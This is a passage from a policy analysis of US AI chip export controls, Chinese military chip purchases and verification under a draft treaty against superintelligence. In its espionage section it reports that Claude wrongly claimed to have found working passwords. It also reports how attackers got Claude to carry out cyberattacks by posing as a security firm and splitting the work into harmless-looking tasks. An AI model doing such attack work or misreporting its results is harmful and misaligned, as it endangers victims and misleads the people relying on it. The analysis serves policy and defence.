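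Foreign buyers may also not want chips that report to an American company or government. China raised security concerns about the H20 before it restricted imports of the chip, and other countries could do the same if they had a good alternative. The bill's waiver would let Commerce suspend the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and went against national security interests, and if its other powers had failed to deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

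Buyers could also benefit, because the bill asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have these mechanisms. A Malaysian company might accept tracking if it meant getting a license in weeks instead of months. Investors in two foreign neoclouds, IREN and Nebius, did not seem worried by Nvidia's announcement. Moran reports that both companies' shares rose about 9% afterwards, though the rise may have had other causes.

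### What an international inspectorate could reuse

A list of chips is the most useful thing the bill could leave to an international inspectorate. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling or guarding it. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. That seems right, since recording a sale when it happens is much easier than reconstructing it years afterwards from the files of a company that may have closed.

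Random sampling and tests of working servers would also carry over. The sampling arithmetic is the same whoever does the counting, and each side can compare serial numbers with a list without trusting the other's software. China might still object to visits at short notice, especially at sites its military uses, and the United States would probably object too.

Beijing would almost certainly refuse signal checks in the form Nvidia is introducing. The checks would require Chinese data centers to run an American company's software and connect to a server that the company or an American agency controlled. Beijing would also expect the results to reach the officials who decide which Chinese companies go on the Entity List.

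Inspectors could fix some of these problems by bringing a device that engineers from both countries had examined, plugging it in at the data center and collecting the signatures there. This would also locate chips more accurately. Export enforcement only requires knowing that a chip is outside China, but inspectors inside China would need to know which building it was in. A circle of 500 km around Shanghai includes Hangzhou, Nanjing and many data centers.

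Local checks would not solve the problem of the keys. Nvidia puts the keys in its own chips, and Chinese officials might suspect that it had added something else. American officials would be just as suspicious of Huawei's chips, which would need their own keys. Each government would probably want to take apart a random sample of the other's chips before relying on the signatures.

The bill would also not help an inspectorate locate chips in the United States, because it exempts every chip there. An agreement that limited both countries would have to cover those chips, and American companies would have to show foreign inspectors where their chips were.

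## Chinese military and intelligence users, and how much computing they need

A location check can show that a chip is in China, but not whether the Chinese military is using it. The best public evidence of military use comes from the many purchase notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and universities working with it have posted. These buyers have sought restricted Nvidia chips hundreds of times, usually a few at a time, though the notices seldom show whether the chips arrived. Most of the uses mentioned in the notices need far less computing than training a leading model. Limiting how many chips enter China can therefore slow large training runs, but it can hardly keep the military from getting a few servers.

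### Orders from military units

A procurement notice may be a request, which shows that a unit wanted something, or an award, which shows that a supplier agreed to provide it. Neither shows that the goods arrived, and secret purchases don't appear at all.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, draws on the largest collection of records. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific model of AI chip or similar processor. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records rather than chips, and some of the records date from before the United States restricted the model in question. The buyers include the military's own Rocket Force, Air Force and Cyberspace Force.

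John Costello, who wrote the report, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That goes further than his evidence, because the records do not document final delivery, as the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out. Still, nearly every branch of the military kept ordering for years, which would be odd if nothing ever arrived.

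The biggest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it for a cluster of 474 servers. If each server held eight AI chips, the cluster would have about 3,800. But the price comes to about $116,000 a server, less than half the price of the H100 servers in the Lui case, so the university's servers probably held older chips or fewer of them.

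*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the Chinese military wants AI for. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them by hand, but did not count chips. A follow-up by McFaul and Bresnick based on newer documents, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one from a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in May 2025. McFaul and Bresnick say that their documents cannot show how much American hardware the PLA uses, and that many of the requests require Chinese technology.

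In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also reported that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's chips. According to SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, the commission cited CSET's April study for this, so its report does not appear to be separate confirmation.

### Universities with military ties

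The evidence on universities is stronger on purchases but weaker on the military. For its September 2026 study, C4ADS used Chinese government procurement records to trace 56 restricted chips, costing $1.7 million in all, to universities and research institutes. The chips were often part of much larger orders, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established license to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry, but the government ties mean little because nearly all Chinese universities are public.

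Some of the defense ties are distant too. An earlier fact sheet, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), lists four A100s for a communications platform at a state-owned institute under the industry ministry. It also lists a tender, not yet awarded, in which Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a ship design institute ultimately owned by a state defense manufacturer, but it may have wanted this hardware only for the terminal.

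The link to the military is closer for the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that train engineers for the arms industry. Bloomberg reporters found two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, trying to rent access to H200s, along with five other universities that support the armed forces. They also found more than 25 military-linked universities and laboratories that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, the records showed no sign of export violations or requests for large numbers of chips.

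About a quarter of employed graduates from those two universities went to defense contractors in 2019, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, which also checked the companies Nvidia lists as partners in China against procurement records. At least 23 of these companies had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000, slightly less than one of the H100 servers in the Lui case. Some contracts may not have involved Nvidia products, because the records also include lower-end chips and ordinary computers.

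Patents are stronger evidence of use, since the inventors describe equipment they say they worked with. Reuters found 35 patents that mention A100s, most from the National University of Defense Technology and other institutions that do military research. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance*, nobody knows whether the institutions bought the chips before or after the controls. In March 2026 Reuters reported more recent purchases. dearhueman's *Chinese Military Universities Bought Sanctioned Nvidia AI Chips Through Super Micro* (2026) reports that four universities, two with documented PLA ties, bought Supermicro servers with A100s in 2025 and 2026.

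### What officials say about DeepSeek

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, as quoted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official also said DeepSeek had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to try to get restricted chips. Other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s, but heise online's *Deepseek to secretly help China's People's Army* reports that the number is unclear and that Nvidia says DeepSeek used legally acquired H800s.

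DeepSeek's name appears more than 150 times in PLA procurement records, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025). This is good evidence that the military wants DeepSeek's models but weak evidence that the company helps it, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a defense contractor can download a model and build a targeting system on it without the company's involvement. The official said that DeepSeek's help went well beyond publishing its models and included giving user data to Chinese intelligence. If this is true, the company is a willing partner, but outsiders have no evidence for it except the official's statement.

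### What the chips are for

Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read concern finding and following targets. Units wanted software to recognize ships and vehicles in satellite and drone images, see through camouflage and pick out submarines in sonar recordings. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted decision-support software, which combines reports from many sources and suggests a plan, or tools for making deepfakes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons.

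Training an image recognition model takes far less computing than training a language model. Training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, on about 1.2 million pictures takes roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that in a few hours, and DeepSeek-R1 took over a million times as much. A military system would be larger and its designers would train many versions, but they would still need only servers, not a giant data center. They may have more trouble finding pictures than computing power. According to SANA's summary of the commission's report, some Chinese researchers consider the shortage of varied, realistic data an obstacle for unmanned systems.

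Once trained, the model can run on a small computer inside the vehicle. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes a request, later withdrawn, for a small Nvidia Jetson module to go in a 33-pound robot dog.

Language models need more memory, but still not many chips. The same article reports requests for at least eight H20s to run the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes. Eight H20s with 96 gigabytes each have 768 gigabytes in total, so one server is enough.

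The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to use two smaller models, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, in research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Three H100s could hold both models at two bytes per parameter. The other thirteen would let several people work at once or let the laboratory adapt a model to its own data. Adjusting every weight in the larger model with a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes.

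Some of the work is password cracking rather than AI. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s and specified that they must run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password. Hashcat guesses a password, scrambles it in the same way and checks for a match. An A100 can test around 60 billion guesses a second against MD5, an outdated scrambling method. If each server had eight chips, the unit could try every possible eight-character password in about an hour. Newer methods are deliberately slow and could take the same servers centuries, but many old systems are still in use.

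### A few servers and a training run

The table compares known purchases with the number of chips needed for large training runs, at the working rate assumed earlier. It counts every chip as an H100, which overstates the computing power of the many A100s in these records, since an A100 does only about a third as much arithmetic.

| Purchase or cluster | Chips | Time to repeat DeepSeek-R1's training | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
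|---|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 | 20 years | Almost 500 years |
| University purchases that C4ADS found | 56 | Almost 6 years | About 140 years |
| One reported smuggling order | 2,400 | 7 weeks | Over 3 years |
| Defense university's cluster, if each server held eight chips | 3,800 | 1 month | 2 years |
| Cluster for a very large run | 50,000 | 2 days | 2 months |

The smuggling order, which CNAS cites from a press report, was worth $120 million and went to an unidentified customer in China. It contained more than 40 times as many chips as all the university purchases C4ADS found.

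The military's total is harder to estimate. Thubron writes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that many of the records are for a single server with eight chips or for rented computing. If each of WireScreen's 540 records were for one such server, and every seller delivered, the military would have received about 4,300 chips in seven years. That is under 1% of the 466,000 chips that smugglers brought into China in two years, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. The military's true total could be many times higher, because it may keep its largest orders secret, or lower, because some requests failed and units posted them again.

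Even if the controls stopped 99% of smuggling, the remaining chips could still meet all the demand shown in public military records. A military buyer who wants sixteen H100s can outbid a commercial buyer such as an online shop, or use chips that entered China lawfully years ago.

A military buyer can also rent computing power. A PLA logistics force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing capacity. Renting leaves no shipment for customs officers to stop. The November rule on remote access is about data centers abroad, so it doesn't cover this kind of rental. Another PLA unit asked in 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide A100s or their predecessor, the V100. That is about 1,100 processor cores running for a year, and only ten to twenty modern servers are needed to provide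 that many cores.

The controls have had some effect on military buyers. Costello told the Times that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the Cyberspace Force, had to repeat some of its requests after the 2022 and 2023 rules. Units lowered their technical requirements or bought through new suppliers, some of them shell companies, and needed about a year to adapt. Such delays are useful to the United States if it is developing its own weapons in the meantime, but they fall far short of keeping the chips out of military hands, which politicians often describe as the aim.

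### Models that civilian firms train

McFaul and Bresnick have a good reply to the argument from small numbers. The PLA doesn't need to train a leading model because Chinese companies do it. As far as the two researchers know, China's best models come from companies, not the government. The PLA has asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, and these companies trained many of their models on American-designed chips. If controls slow the companies down, the military will have to wait longer for better models.

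Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One unit in Anhui province wanted a hacker training range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent penetration". CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that nearly three quarters of 338 military AI suppliers reported no state ownership. China's official policy is to get private firms to serve the military, so selling to a civilian buyer doesn't guarantee civilian use.

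A better model probably makes a large difference to hacking and to any staff work that involves reading thousands of documents, but it matters much less for spotting ships in satellite images. The Chinese military can also use models from other countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's LLaMA for military use. Meta had trained LLaMA on chips in the United States.

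The argument also changes the purpose of the controls, which would have to hold back China's whole AI industry, including companies that make shopping assistants, because the military might use any of their models. The condition against military use in US licenses for H200 chips doesn't fit that aim. Alibaba could comply in good faith, train a model on the chips and publish the model, and the PLA could download it the same day.

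### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says the Chinese military doesn't depend on its chips. Its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. The company told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think the military would rely on a few dozen second-hand chips.

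Some of the evidence supports Nvidia's position. Chinese rules encourage the military to buy domestic technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates using and seeking Huawei's chips, according to Taipei Times (2025). Fifteen of the patents Reuters reviewed mention Huawei's Ascend line. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026. An army would also take a risk by building its weapons around a foreign supplier that could cut it off.

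But a military can use a chip without depending on it. Northwestern Polytechnical University and the H100 laboratory evidently preferred Nvidia, perhaps because much research software was written for Nvidia's chips and a small team has no time to convert it. UA.News' *US Commission* reports that the commission considers this software one of China's unsolved problems, along with making advanced processors and memory. Nvidia also told Tom's Hardware that military use would be a "nonstarter" without its support and maintenance. The patents suggest that military researchers manage without them, and Thubron mentions a growing number of Chinese businesses that repair Nvidia's chips.

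Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips is relevant only to the very largest systems. It is a fair answer to the claim that these purchases give the PLA a leading model of its own, but it is not relevant to smaller uses, such as a cyber unit with four servers and a password cracker.

### Espionage with an American model

Chinese spies may not need chips of their own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic noticed the attackers in mid-September and closed their accounts, but by then they had broken into a small number of the targets.

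By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by likely value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

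Outside experts doubted parts of this. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and code samples, that security companies usually share to help others detect the same intruder. It also didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others noted that the group had used familiar tools and mostly failed. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

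The percentage is the weakest part of Anthropic's account, because there is no obvious way to measure shares of the work in a break-in. Choosing the target is one decision, while scanning its network may take thousands of steps. Anthropic also benefits from a dramatic story, since it sells AI for cyber defense and argues publicly that AI is dangerous. But it admitted that its product had helped spies, and its report included unflattering details, such as Claude claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. The basic claim, that hackers used Claude to automate much of an attack, is easier to believe than the attribution or the exact percentage.

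If the attribution is right, a state-linked group gained access to one of the best American models by opening accounts. The chips stayed with Anthropic and its cloud suppliers, so export controls on chips did not apply, and neither tighter controls nor location checks would have helped. The useful defenses were Anthropic's checks on who its customers were, its training of the model to refuse, and its monitoring for suspicious activity. Those defenses work only while attackers need Anthropic's servers. A group with a capable enough open model could run it on a few servers of its own, where no company would be monitoring its use.

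## A draft treaty against superintelligence and the smuggled chips

Most of the Chinese military's known requests for chips are small, and a treaty against superintelligence could ignore many of them. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, but would put larger groups of AI chips under inspection and ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Smuggled chips are a problem because nobody has a list of them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. With 10,000 of them, a developer could break the ban in three days. A secret run hundreds of times larger would be much harder, because it would need a lot of electricity and many people who might talk.

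### What the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. They don't think AI developers are on course to make superintelligence safe, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping its development, for decades if necessary. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much computation would produce such a system, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count.

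Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and training data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft bans larger runs, though a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many. The draft forbids anyone to train these models further with more than 10^23 FLOP, but it doesn't recall them.

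The 16-chip limit applies to chips in one place or joined by fast links. Two servers with eight H100s each would be legal anywhere, but a third in the same building would make the whole group subject to inspection. Owners of larger groups would have to keep them at declared, continuously monitored sites, where they could keep running existing models. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

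The draft treaty would also ban some research, including work on making general-purpose models much cheaper to train, spreading training across many sites and designing better AI chips. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Countries that broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and tried to build superintelligence, would face sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers.

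### How long a banned run takes

How dangerous a stock of uncounted chips is depends partly on how fast it could finish a run. At the working rate assumed earlier, 40% of its 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Sixteen chips would need about five years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds) to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table also includes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft's limit. The power figures are based on an assumed 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server and exclude cooling.

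| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 750 | 0.9 megawatts | 39 days | 53 years |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 660,000 | 825 megawatts | 1 hour | 3 weeks |

Scher and colleagues give two years instead of five for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, and chips that sustain 50% of their rated speed. These assumptions would cut all the times in the table by 60%. Their draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so switching to them wouldn't get around the limit, but it would let a cheat finish a run of any size sooner.

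The second row shows the most capacity that a foreign data center can now provide to Chinese companies without a US license. The US rule therefore allows each such data center to host a training run that the draft treaty would ban.

The last row is only a theoretical maximum, because the smuggled chips belong to many owners and differ in type. A more realistic question is what a small share of them could do. Ten thousand H100s are 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and 100,000 are 15%.

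A run just over the limit would not produce anything dangerous by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation, and anyone can download it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin between a violation and a catastrophe. For now, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would matter mainly as evidence that a party was cheating. A secret run 500 times that size would take something like 100,000 H100s, or several years with fewer chips.

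Epoch AI's estimate is too uncertain for inspectors to use it to check whether they have found all the chips. If China declared 400,000 H100 equivalents, that could be the full amount, or China could be hiding several hundred thousand more.

### What hinders a secret run

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, not counting cooling. Its large transmission lines would be visible in public satellite images, and its waste heat would be visible in infrared images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

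A government could disguise the chips' power use by putting them in a plant that already uses a lot of electricity. A large aluminum smelter can draw around 500 megawatts, so 10,000 chips would add only 2.5% to its consumption. The draft suggests sending inspectors to smelters and desalination plants for this reason.

Another way to hide a large cluster is to break it up. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Twenty such groups would make 100,000 chips, with each site using only about 6 megawatts. The run would probably be slower, because distant sites have slower links than those inside a data center. But they expect a cheat to accept such a slowdown, and they recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on a search for secret data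 centers.

The project's own staff may be the most serious obstacle. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. Chinese teams are smaller, but the DeepSeek-V3 paper has 199 authors. These lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centers.

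If each of 200 people had a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If careful selection and fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that chance falls to 18%. The true figure could be lower, since people in a secret project watch one another and don't decide independently. Baker and colleagues add that this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a project will need fewer people.

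A hidden stock also loses value with age. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, and Nvidia won't repair large clusters of smuggled ones. By 2030 many of the chips smuggled in 2024 will have failed or become too inefficient to be worth running. Chips smuggled in just before an agreement would be the greater worry.

### How the draft would find the smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China by late 2025, a range that includes Epoch AI's median estimate. Under their plan for finding these chips, inspectors would begin monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the rest could take two years.

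Starting with the largest data centers should bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because relatively few hold most of the world's AI chips. But this is based on data about known AI supercomputers, and smuggled chips may be more scattered, since many reportedly arrived in orders of a few hundred. The schedule also contradicts the draft, which gives each country 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips.

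The Chinese government would have to do most of the searching in China. It would order owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centers. To find smuggled chips, Scher and colleagues suggest watching dealers and repair shops, and having police pose as buyers or sellers. Repair shops are worth watching because owners of smuggled chips can't go to Nvidia for repairs. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a monitored site. They could buy broken chips too, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

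The draft also requires countries to include serial numbers in their declarations where available. Inspectors could check these against server makers' sales records, as an investigator could in the Megaspeed case, and follow up on any server that no country had declared.

Owners of smuggled chips might have good reason not to declare them, though. Buying the chips was generally legal in China, but the declarations would also go to the United States, which could blacklist the owners or take action against their suppliers. The draft suggests paying owners but doesn't promise them immunity. A complete inventory would probably require an amnesty, which would be awkward for American prosecutors in the middle of a smuggling trial.

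If a country suspected another of having a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials could check people and vehicles leaving the site. Moving thousands of servers out in time would be difficult.

But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. A veto under the draft would look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal how many chips were in the building.

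### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a data center did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the data center did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. The researchers describe six methods, which they call layers. In principle, each layer could cover all four tasks, so if one failed, the others would serve as backups.

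| Layer | How it works | Could it find chips smuggled before the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of their work, or refuse to run without approval | No, unless the features were already built in |
| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | No, because inspectors must know where to attach them |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare a chip's power use with its declared work | No, because inspectors must know where to install them |
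| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | Possibly |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Possibly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another's projects | Possibly, even if the host refuses to cooperate |

The technical layers can deal with attempts to hide new chips. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or manufacturers could build servers that stop working without regular approval. Baker and colleagues admit that existing chips would be a challenge, though inspectors might be able to locate many of them. Finding the others would depend mainly on people who know about them and on spies.

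Technical checks would still be important at declared sites, because a country might find it easier to misuse a known data center than to build a secret one. Inspectors could compare the total computing done with the total needed for the declared work. The comparison would have to be extremely precise to enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors could account for 99% of the computing in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the other 1% would equal the work of 1,000 chips, which could complete a banned run in 29 days.

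Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch larger violations than that, by projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 2,000 H100s for two months would already amount to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They also accept that their external sensors would leave substantial margins of error. The draft might therefore need a higher limit or much more intrusive inspections.

For data centers that only run existing models, Scher and Thiergart favor the simpler check of slowing the links between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together normally have to exchange updates to all its parameters. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one update is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link of one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and training requires many thousands of updates. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so the same link could still serve customers.

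Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links inside it and slow ones outside. Under the assumptions above, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check them in other ways. Cheats could also use training methods that exchange less data, which is one reason the draft would ban research on them.

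Scher and Thiergart expect most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of development, though they think inspectors with physical access could often fill in for them in the meantime. Security features inside chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke into a certified Intel security component with a laptop. They also estimate that replacing 4 million H100s because of a design flaw would cost about $120 billion.

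### Espionage as a way to check

An agreement on AI would depend on espionage, which governments usually treat as a reason to distrust a rival. The draft calls on each country to watch the others by its own methods, known as national technical means, and forbids the others to interfere or deliberately conceal violations. Scher and colleagues took this language from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and their definition of national technical means also covers cyber intelligence. They require parties to act consistently with international law, but they come close to accepting that American and Chinese spies will break into each other's computers to look for hidden training runs.

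Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for this. Intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency find undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to expose the other's cheating.

Those countries could not always check what the two told them. A government may reveal how it got its evidence by showing it, but is unlikely to be believed if it doesn't. The same problem affects the allegation about Alice Huang of Megaspeed, which reportedly rests on classified surveillance.

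Whistleblowers can sometimes provide evidence that is easier to share. The draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel contracts that required their silence and offer asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, and let employees see parts of what their employer had declared so that they could recognize a lie. But an engineer on a secret project would have to rely for protection on a government that was already breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that some would speak up anyway because they feared superintelligence themselves.

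*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, goes further and relies on spying and sabotage even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect governments to watch one another's AI projects and sabotage any that might give one country dominance. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it would deter governments from seeking dominance.

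Hidden chips are a serious problem for this strategy, because a government can't sabotage a data center it hasn't found. To stop a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would have to find the cluster within five months. A government could also start a war by mistakenly attacking a harmless data center.

The draft also permits sabotage and strikes, but it includes rules meant to make such mistakes less likely. It defines violations in advance, and a country asked about a suspicious site has five days to explain. If the explanation isn't convincing, the party that asked can request an inspection. In an emergency, however, a country could attack first and justify the attack afterward.

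### Secrets that inspectors could take home

An inspector with enough access to verify a developer's claims may also be able to steal its secrets. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. Each would receive a list of the other's AI chip locations, which could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same risk.

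Code and training data are more sensitive. American developers who accuse Chinese companies of copying their models would have to show their code to Chinese officials before any run above 10^22 FLOP. To limit the risk of theft, the draft requires access to be supervised and recorded, and forbids inspectors to take data away. It also restricts these runs to methods from an approved list, which should leave fewer new ideas to steal.

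Baker and colleagues describe a method of inspection that would reveal less. The two sides would set up a small computing center that neither fully controlled. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results, while the inspected side would control what left the building. The center would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and report only whether the results matched, which is too little data to contain a terabyte of model weights. The inspected side might still need to shield the room against radio signals.

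The UK AI Security Institute tried parts of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, running confidential safety tests using security features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably get past those features, so the pilot doesn't show that the method would work between hostile states.

Searching for hidden chips could expose other secrets, because inspectors would have to enter a suspicious building to confirm that it isn't a data center, and it might be a weapons laboratory. The draft therefore allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, by people whom both the host and the accuser have approved. These limits protect legitimate secrets but also make cheating easier to hide.

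### Better algorithms, old limits and political will

Many of the best objections to the draft appear in the draft itself. One is that its limits would soon be out of date if AI research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. At that rate, by the end of 2026 a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth as much computation, which is well under the limit. Sixteen H100s could complete that training in 20 months.

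To keep the same level of protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. During the third year it would drop below a single H100, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. A breakthrough could force these cuts much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the basic design of current language models, by itself reduced the computing power needed by a factor of seven.

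Better algorithms would also make the smuggled chips more dangerous. Ten thousand hidden H100s would take four years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. After two more years of algorithmic progress at the same rate, they could train an equally capable model in a little over five months.

The draft would ban the research, but this is its hardest rule to enforce. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, by the authors' estimate, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential. Inspectors could interview many of these people and track where they work. But millions of others have some technical knowledge of AI, and a few researchers could secretly test new ideas on 16 legal chips. They might not find anything important, but if they did, they could email it abroad.

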